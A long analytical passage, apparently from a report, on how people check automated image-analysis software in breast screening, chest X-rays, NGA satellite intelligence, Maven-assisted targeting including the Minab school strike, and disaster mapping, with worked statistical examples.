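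A first reading without the software therefore seems to offer some legal protection, but it takes time that programmes hoped to save. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether such a reading would help when the software also misses the abnormality. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims are settled before a jury hears them.

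### Pressure to agree with the software

Doctors may judge each other much as jurors do. Tacconelli and colleagues described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor either followed or rejected software's advice on the chemotherapy dose. The software recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. The study asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for court experts, to rate from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

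| Dose given | Software's advice | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.) Tacconelli and colleagues stress that people rated a doctor higher for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, but made little distinction when the advice was unusual. That comparison mixes the effect of the software with the effect of the dose. With the dose held constant, as in the table, every group rated the doctor higher for following the software. In four of the six comparisons, the difference is larger than chance would easily explain. The effects are small, and the study excluded nearly half of the American participants, many for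 failing attention checks. Choosing a dose is also a different task from reading an image. Still, the results agree with those of the mock jurors.

The safest course for a radiologist is then to recall any woman the software flags. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror studies, told Penn State that disagreeing with the software is too risky for radiologists, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which over 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

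The Scottish GEMINI study suggests how many extra recalls defensive reading could cause. Reviewers there were useful mainly because they felt free to reject the software's flags, and they recalled only 55 of the 1,345 additional women it had flagged. If fear of a lawsuit had led them to recall all of these women, they would have called back another 1,290, about 12 per cent of all the women in the study, and perhaps found a few more cancers.

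Liability also pushes radiologists to agree with the software when it flags nothing, though less strongly. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong all-clear can point out that the software made the same mistake, while one who recalls a healthy woman against the software's advice has to defend the decision alone. Liability can therefore strengthen automation bias in the people a programme keeps to correct the software.

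This could partly change if manufacturers carried more of the risk. *Radiologist burnout* also cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when software causes harm, and another 41 per cent wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share it. The new product liability directive makes it easier to sue the manufacturer but does not change claims against the radiologist. A European radiologist who overrules a correct alarm will therefore be no safer in court than before, particularly since the manufacturer can show that its software found the tumour.

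## How intelligence and relief agencies check automated satellite image analysis

The person who checks the software in a hospital usually also signs the report, but a satellite intelligence finding may pass through several agencies before anyone acts on it, and the person who acts may never see the image. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has publicly described parts of this process, though much of its work is secret.

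### From the satellite to the report

The process starts with deciding where to point satellites, and later checks can't reveal what is in a place that no satellite photographed. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency directs satellites around the clock and wants software to keep offering its collection managers new options as events change.

The next step is automatic detection, in which a trained model marks likely objects in each new image. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that the agency keeps many models because each can suit a different situation. He told The Cipher Brief that a face fills about 80 per cent of the picture at an automatic passport gate, while the things NGA looks for fill about 0.02 per cent.

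The detections reach analysts as alerts. Michele Bredenkamp, who took over from Whitworth in November 2025, told Congress that analysts use them to sort images quickly and decide what to examine (Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*). An analyst then identifies the object and compares it with older images and other intelligence. Whitworth, who spent almost 36 years in targeting, wants several overlapping sources to support an identification. The coordinates must also be right, because correctly identifying a launcher doesn't help if its recorded location is wrong.

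A person can drop out at any of these stages, with different losses.

| Stage | What software can do | What may be lost without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Propose where to point satellites | A reason to look somewhere that nobody watches |
| Detection | Mark likely objects | Objects unlike any in the training images |
| Alert | Rank the marks and send them out | Someone to ask why a place produced no alert |
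| Identification | Name the object | Knowledge of the place, and a reason to doubt the name |
| Comparison | Match the object with other records | The suspicion that two records repeat one old mistake |
| Use | Suggest a response | Someone who can refuse |

Software already does most of the detection, because people could not look at all the images. The comparison stage seems the riskiest to automate, because a mistake missed there goes straight to the person who will act on it.

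### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA was circulating some intelligence that no human had worked on. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that a border on each of these products carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The products reach the highest levels of government, and Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know how the agency had made them so that they could ask more questions if needed.

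The label also has a matrix showing which part of the work the software did, distinguishing automatic exploitation, where software interpreted the image, from automatic dissemination, where software sent out the result. This distinction matters more to a commander than the general warning, because an analyst may have identified the object if software only sent the report. If software also interpreted the image, the commander may be the first person to consider whether the report identifies the object correctly.

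NGA would not release the template or its full text, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes anything about reliability. Nothing Whitworth described would show a commander how often this kind of product is wrong, how old the image is or whether another source agrees. Suppose one model's alarms are right 95 times in 100 and another's 20 times in 100. Reports from both could have the same label and the same marks in the matrix, although a commander should treat them very differently.

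A missing label is not proof of a careful check either. An analyst who approves nearly every detection has still touched the product.

Whitworth said a model may need a human to double-check it in targeting, warning and safety of navigation. Bredenkamp similarly promised in May 2026 that humans would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). That promise is compatible with the label because it covers only some decisions. But somebody must still decide which ones matter most, and a routine map can matter a great deal if a planner later uses it to choose a target.

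### What NGA wants to automate next

Bredenkamp expects the volume of data NGA takes in to more than triple by the 2032 fiscal year. If the number of analysts and their speed stayed the same, the share of images a person examines would fall to less than a third of its current level.

According to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* (2026), the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) asked companies in March 2026 for systems that turn images into maps. The software should find buildings, roads, pipelines and runways, outline them and label each by type. It should also group buildings into larger facilities, such as military bases, and give a confidence measure to guide the analysts who check and correct the map. NGA wants accuracy of at least 90 per cent, and 99 per cent for some types of feature.

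In a city of 100,000 buildings, software could make 10,000 mistakes at 90 per cent accuracy and 1,000 at 99 per cent, depending on whether a slightly crooked outline counts as a mistake. At ten seconds a building, an analyst would need about 278 hours to check them all, but only about 42 to check the 15,000 with the lowest confidence scores. The shorter check works well if most of the mistakes are among those 15,000, but it misses mistakes the software makes with high confidence, for example about what people use a building for, which may not be visible from the roof.

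In July 2026, NGA made a second request, this time for software that detects changes anywhere in the world. The agency receives hundreds of approved requests for map updates each year, and finding where something important has changed still takes a lot of labour (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). It also wants to run the software on old images on demand.

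Bredenkamp says that AI can handle volume, speed and patterns, while people supply context and ask what a finding means. NGA's analysts seem to agree. Susan Kalweit, then the agency's director of analysis, told Lopez that they welcomed help with monitoring familiar places and thinking up alternative explanations, but did not want a machine to tell them what something meant. They were then spending less than 10 per cent of their time on unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places, work that Kalweit considered the best use of a human brain. Neither Kalweit nor Bredenkamp offered a test of this view of what people are good at.

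The agency's associate operations director, Michael Baker, said in June 2026 that every new recruit must show some ability with AI and data management, and that all existing employees must take training in both (Nextgov's *Want to join NGA?* (2026)). A deputy director for human development had recently worried that employees would come to depend on AI and lose their skills. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some support to that worry. Training in AI may not help, because analysts have to keep reading images themselves to retain that skill.

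### Maven and the choice of targets

The name Maven refers to two programs. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video and satellite images, because it had far more of both than people could review. NGA took over the image-analysis part, now called NGA Maven, in January 2023. The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, is a separate program that combines images, radar, reports and other data so that military staff can plan strikes on one screen. NGA Maven's detections can feed into other systems of this kind.

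Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the Maven Smart System can suggest targets, help staff rank them and recommend weapons. It also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to search and summarise documents. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on the system to identify its top-priority targets.

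Under current American doctrine, a commander, not software, decides whether to attack and must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. A separate step, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but it is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a report in the *Los Angeles Times*.

The Decoder also cites reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, and that American forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days. A thousand suggestions in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers have longer than that for each target, because many people share the work and analysts had prepared some targets years earlier, but the software can still add to their queue quickly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told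 Albergotti that staff might come to rely too much on the machine and cut short their own review.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of that war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The research group Airwars identified the same number of victims by name, as it recounts in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

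The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues used satellite images to show that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016 (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). The watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

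A preliminary military inquiry found that officers at Central Command, which ran the war, had set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labeled the school a military target. An official told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "targeting error". In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base and that this complicated the inquiry (AFP's *US again avoids taking responsibility for Iran school attack* (2026)).

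Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. Intelligence officers are expected to update old target data with images or data from NGA, and investigators have examined NGA's part in what happened. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

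The Decoder cites a report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they were taken after the fence went up, and a careful look at them might have raised doubts. A newer image would have helped only if somebody had compared it with an earlier one or asked what the building was now used for.

Multiple reviews of the target added little protection if they all relied on the same database entry. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of missing an out-of-date entry. Three reviewers who each check fresh evidence would all miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three rely on the entry itself, the chance stays close to 30 per cent.

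In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that the mistake looked like a common human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made such an error, since it could have compared the images or found the school on the internet. That is plausible but untested. Software that relied on the database would have repeated the mistake. Detecting the new fence would not have been enough without a way to correct the database entry, which the analyst in 2019 did not have.

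Those accounts came within three weeks of the strike. More than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. In October, retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by then, so the software's role remains unresolved. Confirming that a person made the final decision would not settle the software's role, because a person can approve a bad suggestion.

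A similar failure occurred in 1999, before any of this software existed. Using old maps, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Responsibility is harder to assign here than for a missed cancer. The commander answers for the decision to strike, but relies on a database that another agency maintains and on images that a third agency interprets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the attack a violation of the laws of war and rejects the idea that this division of work makes it a blameless mistake. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. An injured patient in Europe can ask a court to make a manufacturer disclose its evidence, but in this case the military is investigating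 itself and decides when to publish. Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a release date.

### Damaged buildings after a disaster

Relief agencies also use satellite images to find where disaster victims need help. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the south-eastern United States in 2024, NGA sent staff to help search-and-rescue teams and mapped the areas of greatest destruction. The maps allowed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to start paying assistance to people there. NGA's capabilities guide does not explain how much of the mapping was automated, or how well the maps matched what people later found on the ground.

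A proper test would compare the software's results with those of analysts and of inspectors who went inside the same buildings. Many studies of image software compare it only with experts' readings, as some of the chest X-ray studies do when they treat specialists' opinions as the correct answer. Inspections matter because satellite images mostly show roofs. A house can look untouched from above even if it has flooded or its ground floor has collapsed under an intact roof.

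These invented numbers show how much the comparisons can differ. Inspectors visit 1,000 houses and find 200 badly damaged, but only 120 of those show any damage from above. The analysts and the software each mark houses as damaged using the same satellite image, and 110 houses appear on both lists.

| | Houses marked | Really badly damaged | Share of the 200 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 132 | 108 | 54% |
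| Software | 136 | 96 | 48% |
| Marked by either | 158 | 112 | 56% |

If the developers tested the software against the analysts' map, they would report that it found 110 of 132 damaged houses, or 83 per cent, but it found only 48 per cent of the damaged houses that inspectors identified. An analyst who checked every house would find little more, because most of the missed damage isn't visible in the image. People and software that rely on the same image can miss the same damage, even if their weaknesses are otherwise different.

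How much this matters depends on what the agency does with the map. FEMA needed to know which areas had suffered most, and errors about single houses matter less when officials compare whole districts. If FEMA had used the same map to decide which families to pay, 88 of the 200 families in the example would have received nothing, even with both lists combined. For decisions about payments, a person on the ground and an easy way for families to report missed damage are both better safeguards than a second person at a screen.

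In ground surveys, inspectors usually go first to the places the map shows as most damaged, so they learn more about its false alarms than about the damage it missed. To measure the missed damage, some inspectors would have to visit streets that look undamaged on the map, at a time when they are needed elsewhere.

### Why errors are harder to find than in medicine

Relief workers can eventually inspect the houses in person, but analysts of foreign military sites can rarely visit them. These analysts also have no equivalent of interval cancers, which can show radiologists what they missed at screening. A false identification may be discovered only after someone has acted on it, as in Belgrade, so the known errors are mostly the ones that caused obvious harm.

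Few published figures measure the models' accuracy. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly NGA could run images through its models, and that the delay had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. NGA's page on AI lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection" among the ways Maven has helped commanders, but gives no sensitivity, false-alarm rate or description of the test. The agency has a pilot scheme for accrediting models, which it describes as a standard way to ensure that they are reliable and safe.

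NGA has good reason to keep the results from the public, because an enemy who knew what a model missed could exploit it. But it could still give commanders the model's error rate along with the "machine-generated" label, and perhaps it does. It could measure that rate without access to enemy territory by testing the model on friendly vehicles whose positions it already knows. This test would still be easier than the real task, because friendly forces have less reason to hide from NGA.

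Armies, unlike tumours, deliberately hide and build decoys, such as inflatable launchers. A program can't use shape to tell a good decoy from a real launcher, because both have the same shape. Suppose a region holds 10 real launchers and 30 good decoys, and a program flags 90 per cent of both. It will raise 9 true alarms and 27 false ones, so only one alarm in four will be real, even if the program never mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

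A second kind of sensor can reduce false alarms. If radar picks out 90 per cent of the flagged launchers but only 20 per cent of the flagged decoys, about 8 real launchers and 5 decoys remain, so about three alarms in five are real. This reduction is a strong argument for Whitworth's overlapping sources, as long as one trick can't deceive them all. If the enemy's decoys also fool radar, the second sensor adds almost nothing. An analyst may also notice that a launcher has no tracks leading to it or hasn't moved for a month, though software could learn to look for those signs too.

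Camouflage causes errors that are harder to notice. If nets hide 5 of the 10 launchers, a program that finds 90 per cent of the visible ones finds only 45 per cent of the total. Analysts who checked its work against the same images would still put its sensitivity at 90 per cent. The public accounts of Maven don't include figures on how often decoys or camouflage cause it to make mistakes, or how often analysts catch those mistakes.

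Analysts may also have less time than radiologists to resolve a doubt. A radiologist can recall a woman for further tests, but a mobile launcher may be gone within the hour. This is a reason to accept a faster, less certain check for some targets. It doesn't apply to a building that has been on a target list for years, as the one in Minab probably had, because the building will still be there after somebody has looked at a new image.

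## Letting software clear some images without a human reader

No agency could hire enough people to look at all the ground satellites photograph, so software already clears most of it alone. Hospitals still have a person look at nearly every scan, but autonomous triage would leave the clearly normal ones to software.

### The case for leaving images unread

Radiologists' work has grown faster than their numbers. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the workload of more than 35,000 American academic radiologists rose by 60 per cent between 2008 and 2020. Too few doctors are entering the specialty to keep up. Breast screening programmes are inviting women of a wider range of ages while many regions are short of breast radiologists, according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner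 in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026).

Around 97 per cent of mammograms are normal, according to the software company Vara. In the German PRAIM study, readers spent 39 seconds on an examination that Vara's software had labelled normal, and about one in 7,700 of these examinations had a cancer. At those rates, one reader works for 84 hours to find one cancer, and German screening uses two readers.

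Readers also miss cancers, and double readers in the MASAI trial missed about one in four. A programme can set its software's threshold for clearing images so low that very few cancers fall below it, and the threshold doesn't drift during the day. Healthy women whom the software clears also avoid the risk that a reader will recall them unnecessarily.

The experiments on trust are another reason to let software clear some images alone. Radiologists combined the software's output with their own judgment so badly that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving people and software mostly separate cases. Bernstein and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol to give software and doctors distinct jobs suited to their strengths. A radiologist who never sees an image can't be misled by the software's result, but also can't correct it.

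How much this would relieve the shortage depends on the country. By the Norwegian estimate, double reading takes only 9 per cent of breast radiologists' time, so clearing half of the examinations would free at most 4.5 per cent of their time. The benefit would be much larger where scans wait days to be read or are never read.

### Eye photographs and chest X-rays

The Next Web notes that primary care clinics use IDx-DR, a program for diabetic eye disease that American regulators authorised in 2018. It checks one kind of picture for one disease, in clinics that seldom have an eye specialist.

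Chest X-rays are harder because they can show dozens of abnormalities. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the others to radiologists. The imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit. *AI in Practice*, a SIIM webinar notice, makes the sales claim that the software clears normal examinations "without adding risk".

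*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. On average, the software cleared 42.3 per cent of the X-rays. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8 per cent, with a margin of error from 94.8 to 99.1. Specificity was 94.8 per cent, but its margin of error ran from 53.0 to 99.7, so the software might clear nearly all normal X-rays or only about half of them.

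Three very large studies supplied over 98 per cent of the X-rays. The last column below is based on counts that Vasilev and colleagues calculated from each study's accuracy figures.

| Where | X-rays | Share cleared | Sensitivity | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,090 |
| Visa centres, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 96.2% | 1 in 1,250 |
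| India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 66.7% | 1 in 1,000 |

The Indian software missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, yet the share of abnormal X-rays among those it cleared was about as low as for the others, because only 3 in 1,000 were abnormal to begin with. A company could therefore advertise "only one miss per thousand cleared" whether its program was very good or poor.

The Moscow figures, which come from a study by some of the same researchers, need correcting. The review counts no false alarms, which is possible only if all 260,058 X-rays that the software passed to radiologists were abnormal. That would mean 45 per cent of X-rays from a general population were abnormal, but Vasilev and colleagues put the usual range at 1 to 20 per cent. If the true share were 10 per cent, the software's sensitivity would still be 99.5 per cent, but its specificity would be about 61 per cent instead of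 100.

Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and five had a high risk of bias. Vasilev and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low but still conclude that such software is ready for clinical use. Their best support is the comparison with radiologists. In a Danish hospital study, software flagged 99.1 per cent of abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' reports identified 72.3 per cent. To miss so few abnormal X-rays, however, the software could clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones.

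Patients might also get results sooner. In a Singapore study from the same review, the software finished its assessments an average of nearly 14 hours before the radiologists approved their reports.

The Moscow researchers calculate that autonomous triage cut costs by 43.7 per cent. They propose having a second program check each X-ray, which would reduce the saving to 40.4 per cent. They expect this second check to eliminate clinically significant errors, but it would do so only if the two programs never missed the same abnormality.

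### A trial in Córdoba

For breast screening, the closest test of autonomous triage is AITIC, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the program Transpara scored 31,301 women's examinations from 1 to 10, as in MASAI. One radiologist read the low-scoring examinations in MASAI, but in AITIC the software reported those with scores of 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

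Radiologists also double-read every examination in the usual way, without software, so no woman's result depended on the software alone. The researchers could also compare the two methods on the same images.

| | Standard double reading | Software clears low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without a human reader | 0 | 19,917 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
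| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The software strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but it also missed 24 that standard reading caught. The software had cleared the images in 11 of those 24 cases. The other 13 had gone to the radiologists, who did not recall the women.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares the 11 cancers with the 54, but the like-for-like comparison is 24 with 54. ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, states that neither the European nor the American clearance for Transpara covers autonomous use.

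All 54 of the additional cancers were in examinations that people read with the software's help. A programme could have found them and still kept a reader on the low-scoring examinations, so AITIC doesn't show that leaving images unread finds more cancers. But its results do help to estimate how many cancers a reader of those images would find. In standard reading, 10 of the 11 cleared cancers had each been spotted by only one of the two radiologists, so an average single reader would have found about 6 of the 11. Reading all 19,917 examinations at a minute each would have taken that reader 332 hours, or 55 hours per cancer found.

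The cleared group probably had more than 11 cancers. The trial could not use interval cancers to compare the strategies, so nobody knows how many of the cleared women had a cancer that both strategies missed.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, the layered form of mammography. The software strategy detected more cancers than standard reading with ordinary mammography, but only about as many with tomosynthesis. A programme switching to tomosynthesis therefore can't count on extra detections to make up for the cancers in images that no human reads.

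Recalls rose by 15 per cent, but the researchers had said they would accept an increase of no more than 5 per cent. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate passed the test, which cannot be right given that limit.

### What 100,000 examinations would look like

Suppose a programme examines 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer. Software clears half of the examinations, including 2 per cent of the cancers. Twelve women with cancer, about one in every 4,200 women cleared, then get a normal result that no person has checked.

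Radiologists would have missed some of the 12 anyway. In the American records that Bernstein and colleagues analysed, radiologists had missed 19 of 49 cancers that software would have cleared at a cautious setting. At that rate, they would miss about 5 of the 12 and find 7. Double readers as good as those in MASAI already miss 156 of the 600 cancers, so missing those 7 as well would raise the total to 163, unless the readers did better on the images they still saw.

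In return, a programme with double reading would avoid 100,000 readings. At a minute each, that is 1,667 hours, or nearly 240 hours for each of the 7 cancers it would no longer detect. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the radiologists use the time. If they shorten a queue of women with symptoms, they may well find more than 7 cancers sooner.

Software may clear more than the assumed 2 per cent of cancers. An older study in AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* supports the assumption, as do Norwegian tomosynthesis records that Yao and Chae describe, but both results cover only cancers that screening had found. They leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

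| | Share left unread | Share of cancers left unread | Cancers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 50% | 2.0% | All |
| AuntMinnie | 60% | 0% | Found at screening |
| AuntMinnie | 80% | 2.6% | Found at screening |
| Norwegian records | About 70% | 2.7% | Found at screening |
| AITIC | 64% | 4.4% | Found by either strategy |
| Bernstein and colleagues, cautious setting | 36% | 5.7% | All known within a year |
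| Bernstein and colleagues, looser setting | 75% | 25.8% | All known within a year |

The studies also used different programs, so the wider count explains only part of the gap. Bernstein and colleagues used Mirai, an open-source program that estimates a woman's risk of cancer over the following year.

A programme might want to show that fewer than one in 10,000 cleared women has cancer. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cancers among n cleared women is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3 ÷ p, which is known as the rule of three. With p at 1 in 10,000, the programme would need 30,000 cleared examinations with no missed cancers. It would also have to follow those women until their next screening, because a missed cancer may take years to appear.

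The software in the example would almost certainly fail that test, since 30,000 of the examinations it cleared would include about 7 cancers. The programme would have to accept a higher rate of missed cancers or let the software clear fewer women. It can't reasonably demand zero misses, because the radiologists the software would replace also miss some cancers.

### Choosing the cut-off

Bernstein and colleagues propose a way to choose the score below which software may clear an image. Two of them, Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird, also worked on the mock-juror experiments. The team simulated the results of different cut-offs using 114,229 screening mammograms from a Californian health system, of which 864 showed cancer or came from women diagnosed within a year.

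The method starts with the cancers among the cleared examinations. It then subtracts those the radiologists had also missed, because the software would not have caused those misses. It also subtracts any additional cancers that radiologists would find among the remaining images if they had fewer to read and knew that the software had not cleared them. Nobody knows how many that would be. As an illustration, Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists would find 30 per cent of the cancers they had previously missed among those images.

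| | Cautious cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, radiologists had also missed | 19 | 82 |
| Of these, radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed in the remaining images | 129 | 66 |
| Found if readers now catch 30% of those | 39 | 20 |
| Change in missed cancers | 9 fewer | 121 more |
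| False alarms avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The looser cut-off was set by a common statistical rule, which is to maximise sensitivity plus specificity. The rule suits this decision badly because it weights a 1-point loss of sensitivity (about 9 cancers here) the same as a 1-point gain in specificity (about 1,100 healthy women cleared). Even if radiologists found all 66 cancers they had missed in the remaining images, the programme would still miss 75 more cancers than before.

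Bernstein and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead require no overall increase in missed cancers. The cautious cut-off roughly meets that requirement under the 30 per cent assumption. With that cut-off, the number of missed cancers would stay the same if readers caught 23 per cent (30 of 129). In these data, once software cleared more than about 60 per cent of the examinations, no improvement by the readers could make up for the cancers it missed.

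The total number of early diagnoses can stay level while the women who receive them change. At the cautious cut-off, 30 women whose cancers a radiologist had found would lose their early diagnosis, and 39 others would gain one. A health service that judges by the total number of lives saved will accept this, but one of the 30 could fairly object that a person used to look at images like hers.

The simulation also covers only one health system and one software program, and it does not account for how dangerous each cancer was. Bernstein and colleagues recommend that a screening programme run the calculation on its own records and then test how its own radiologists read the remaining images.

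### Vara's certificate and monitoring

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining examinations. The certification covers organised screening, not women who come to a doctor with symptoms. The software is in class IIb, which means medium to high risk, according to MedTech Dive. The Next Web reports that Vara has not named the organisation that assessed it.

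Vara relies on PRAIM as evidence, but that study, which the company funded, tested software alongside two radiologists, not in place of them. PRAIM can show how many cancers radiologists found among examinations labelled normal, but not how a programme would perform if its radiologists knew that nobody would read those examinations.

The company gives much of the credit for the certificate to ATMON, a system that monitors the software in use. ATMON first sets a threshold for each screening site, because the same program can behave very differently on different equipment. DeVries tested a commercial program on three years of records from a British regional screening programme. The program would have recalled 47.7 per cent of women at its standard threshold, and 13.0 per cent after the researchers adjusted the threshold for the site.

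ATMON then tracks changes in the mammography machines, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If any of these moves outside its limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full human reading. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, compares this to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots.

Vara has not published the limits. One standard method adds up small daily differences from the expected value and raises an alarm when the sum gets too large. This catches a small but lasting change sooner than judging each day separately.

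Some failures would be much easier to catch than others. At a site that examines 100 women a day, the software might normally clear half of them. If a new machine lowered all the scores, the software might clear 60 a day instead. One such day could be chance, but five in a row (300 of 500 women cleared) almost certainly could not, so the site would soon notice that something had changed.

Now suppose that only cancers score lower, perhaps because the new machine blurs one kind of tumour. The site has about 150 women with cancer a year, and the software starts clearing 10 per cent of them instead of 2. Those 12 extra women are too few to noticeably change the share of examinations cleared. The number of cancers that reach a radiologist falls from 147 to 135, which is within the normal variation between years. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the problem, but only after the women had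 become ill.

Vara could detect this sooner by comparing sites. At sites where people still read every image, they would find cancers that the software had given low scores. Vara has tracked the software's cases since 2019, and its staff review disagreements with each radiologist every quarter and check them against biopsy results. But those checks depend on radiologists reading the images, so if every site adopted autonomous triage, the checks would no longer cover the examinations the software cleared.

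A certificate allows Vara to sell the product but does not oblige any screening programme to use it. In Germany, Vara's home country, the screening programme's binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each woman's images independently, according to Eisemann and colleagues. That rule would have to change before the programme could use autonomous triage. Muff expects no immediate adoption, and no national programme appears to have announced any by early December 2026. Denmark's Capital Region has used software to sort mammograms since November 2021, but it sends each one to one or two human readers, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

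### The readers who remain

In the example of 100,000 women, radiologists would read 50,000 examinations containing 588 cancers, so prevalence would rise from 0.6 to about 1.2 per cent. In AITIC it rose from 0.8 to 2.1 per cent. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, but nearly every image would still be normal. In Wolfe's laboratory experiment, a tenfold rise in prevalence, from 1 to 10 per cent, cut misses from 30 to 16 per cent. So higher prevalence alone is unlikely to help radiologists catch the 23 per cent of previously missed cancers needed to break even at the cautious cut-off, though the software's marks might help more.

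Radiologists who know that the software did not clear an image may also recall more healthy women. At Bernstein and colleagues' cautious cut-off, radiologists had recalled 9.3 per cent of the healthy women whose images would still need a reader. If that rate rose to 12.7 per cent, the extra false alarms would offset all 2,444 false alarms that clearing images had avoided. The higher recall rate in AITIC suggests this could happen, although the software's marks may have caused that increase.

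Staffing is also a problem. Mammogram readers in England must each read at least 5,000 women's images a year. A programme that reads 100,000 women's mammograms twice has enough work for 40 readers at that minimum, but only enough for 20 once software clears half. If it lets the other 20 go, it can't return to full human reading when ATMON raises an alarm unless the remaining readers do twice as much work or women wait. To keep people as a fallback, the programme has to keep paying for some of the reading capacity it hoped to save.

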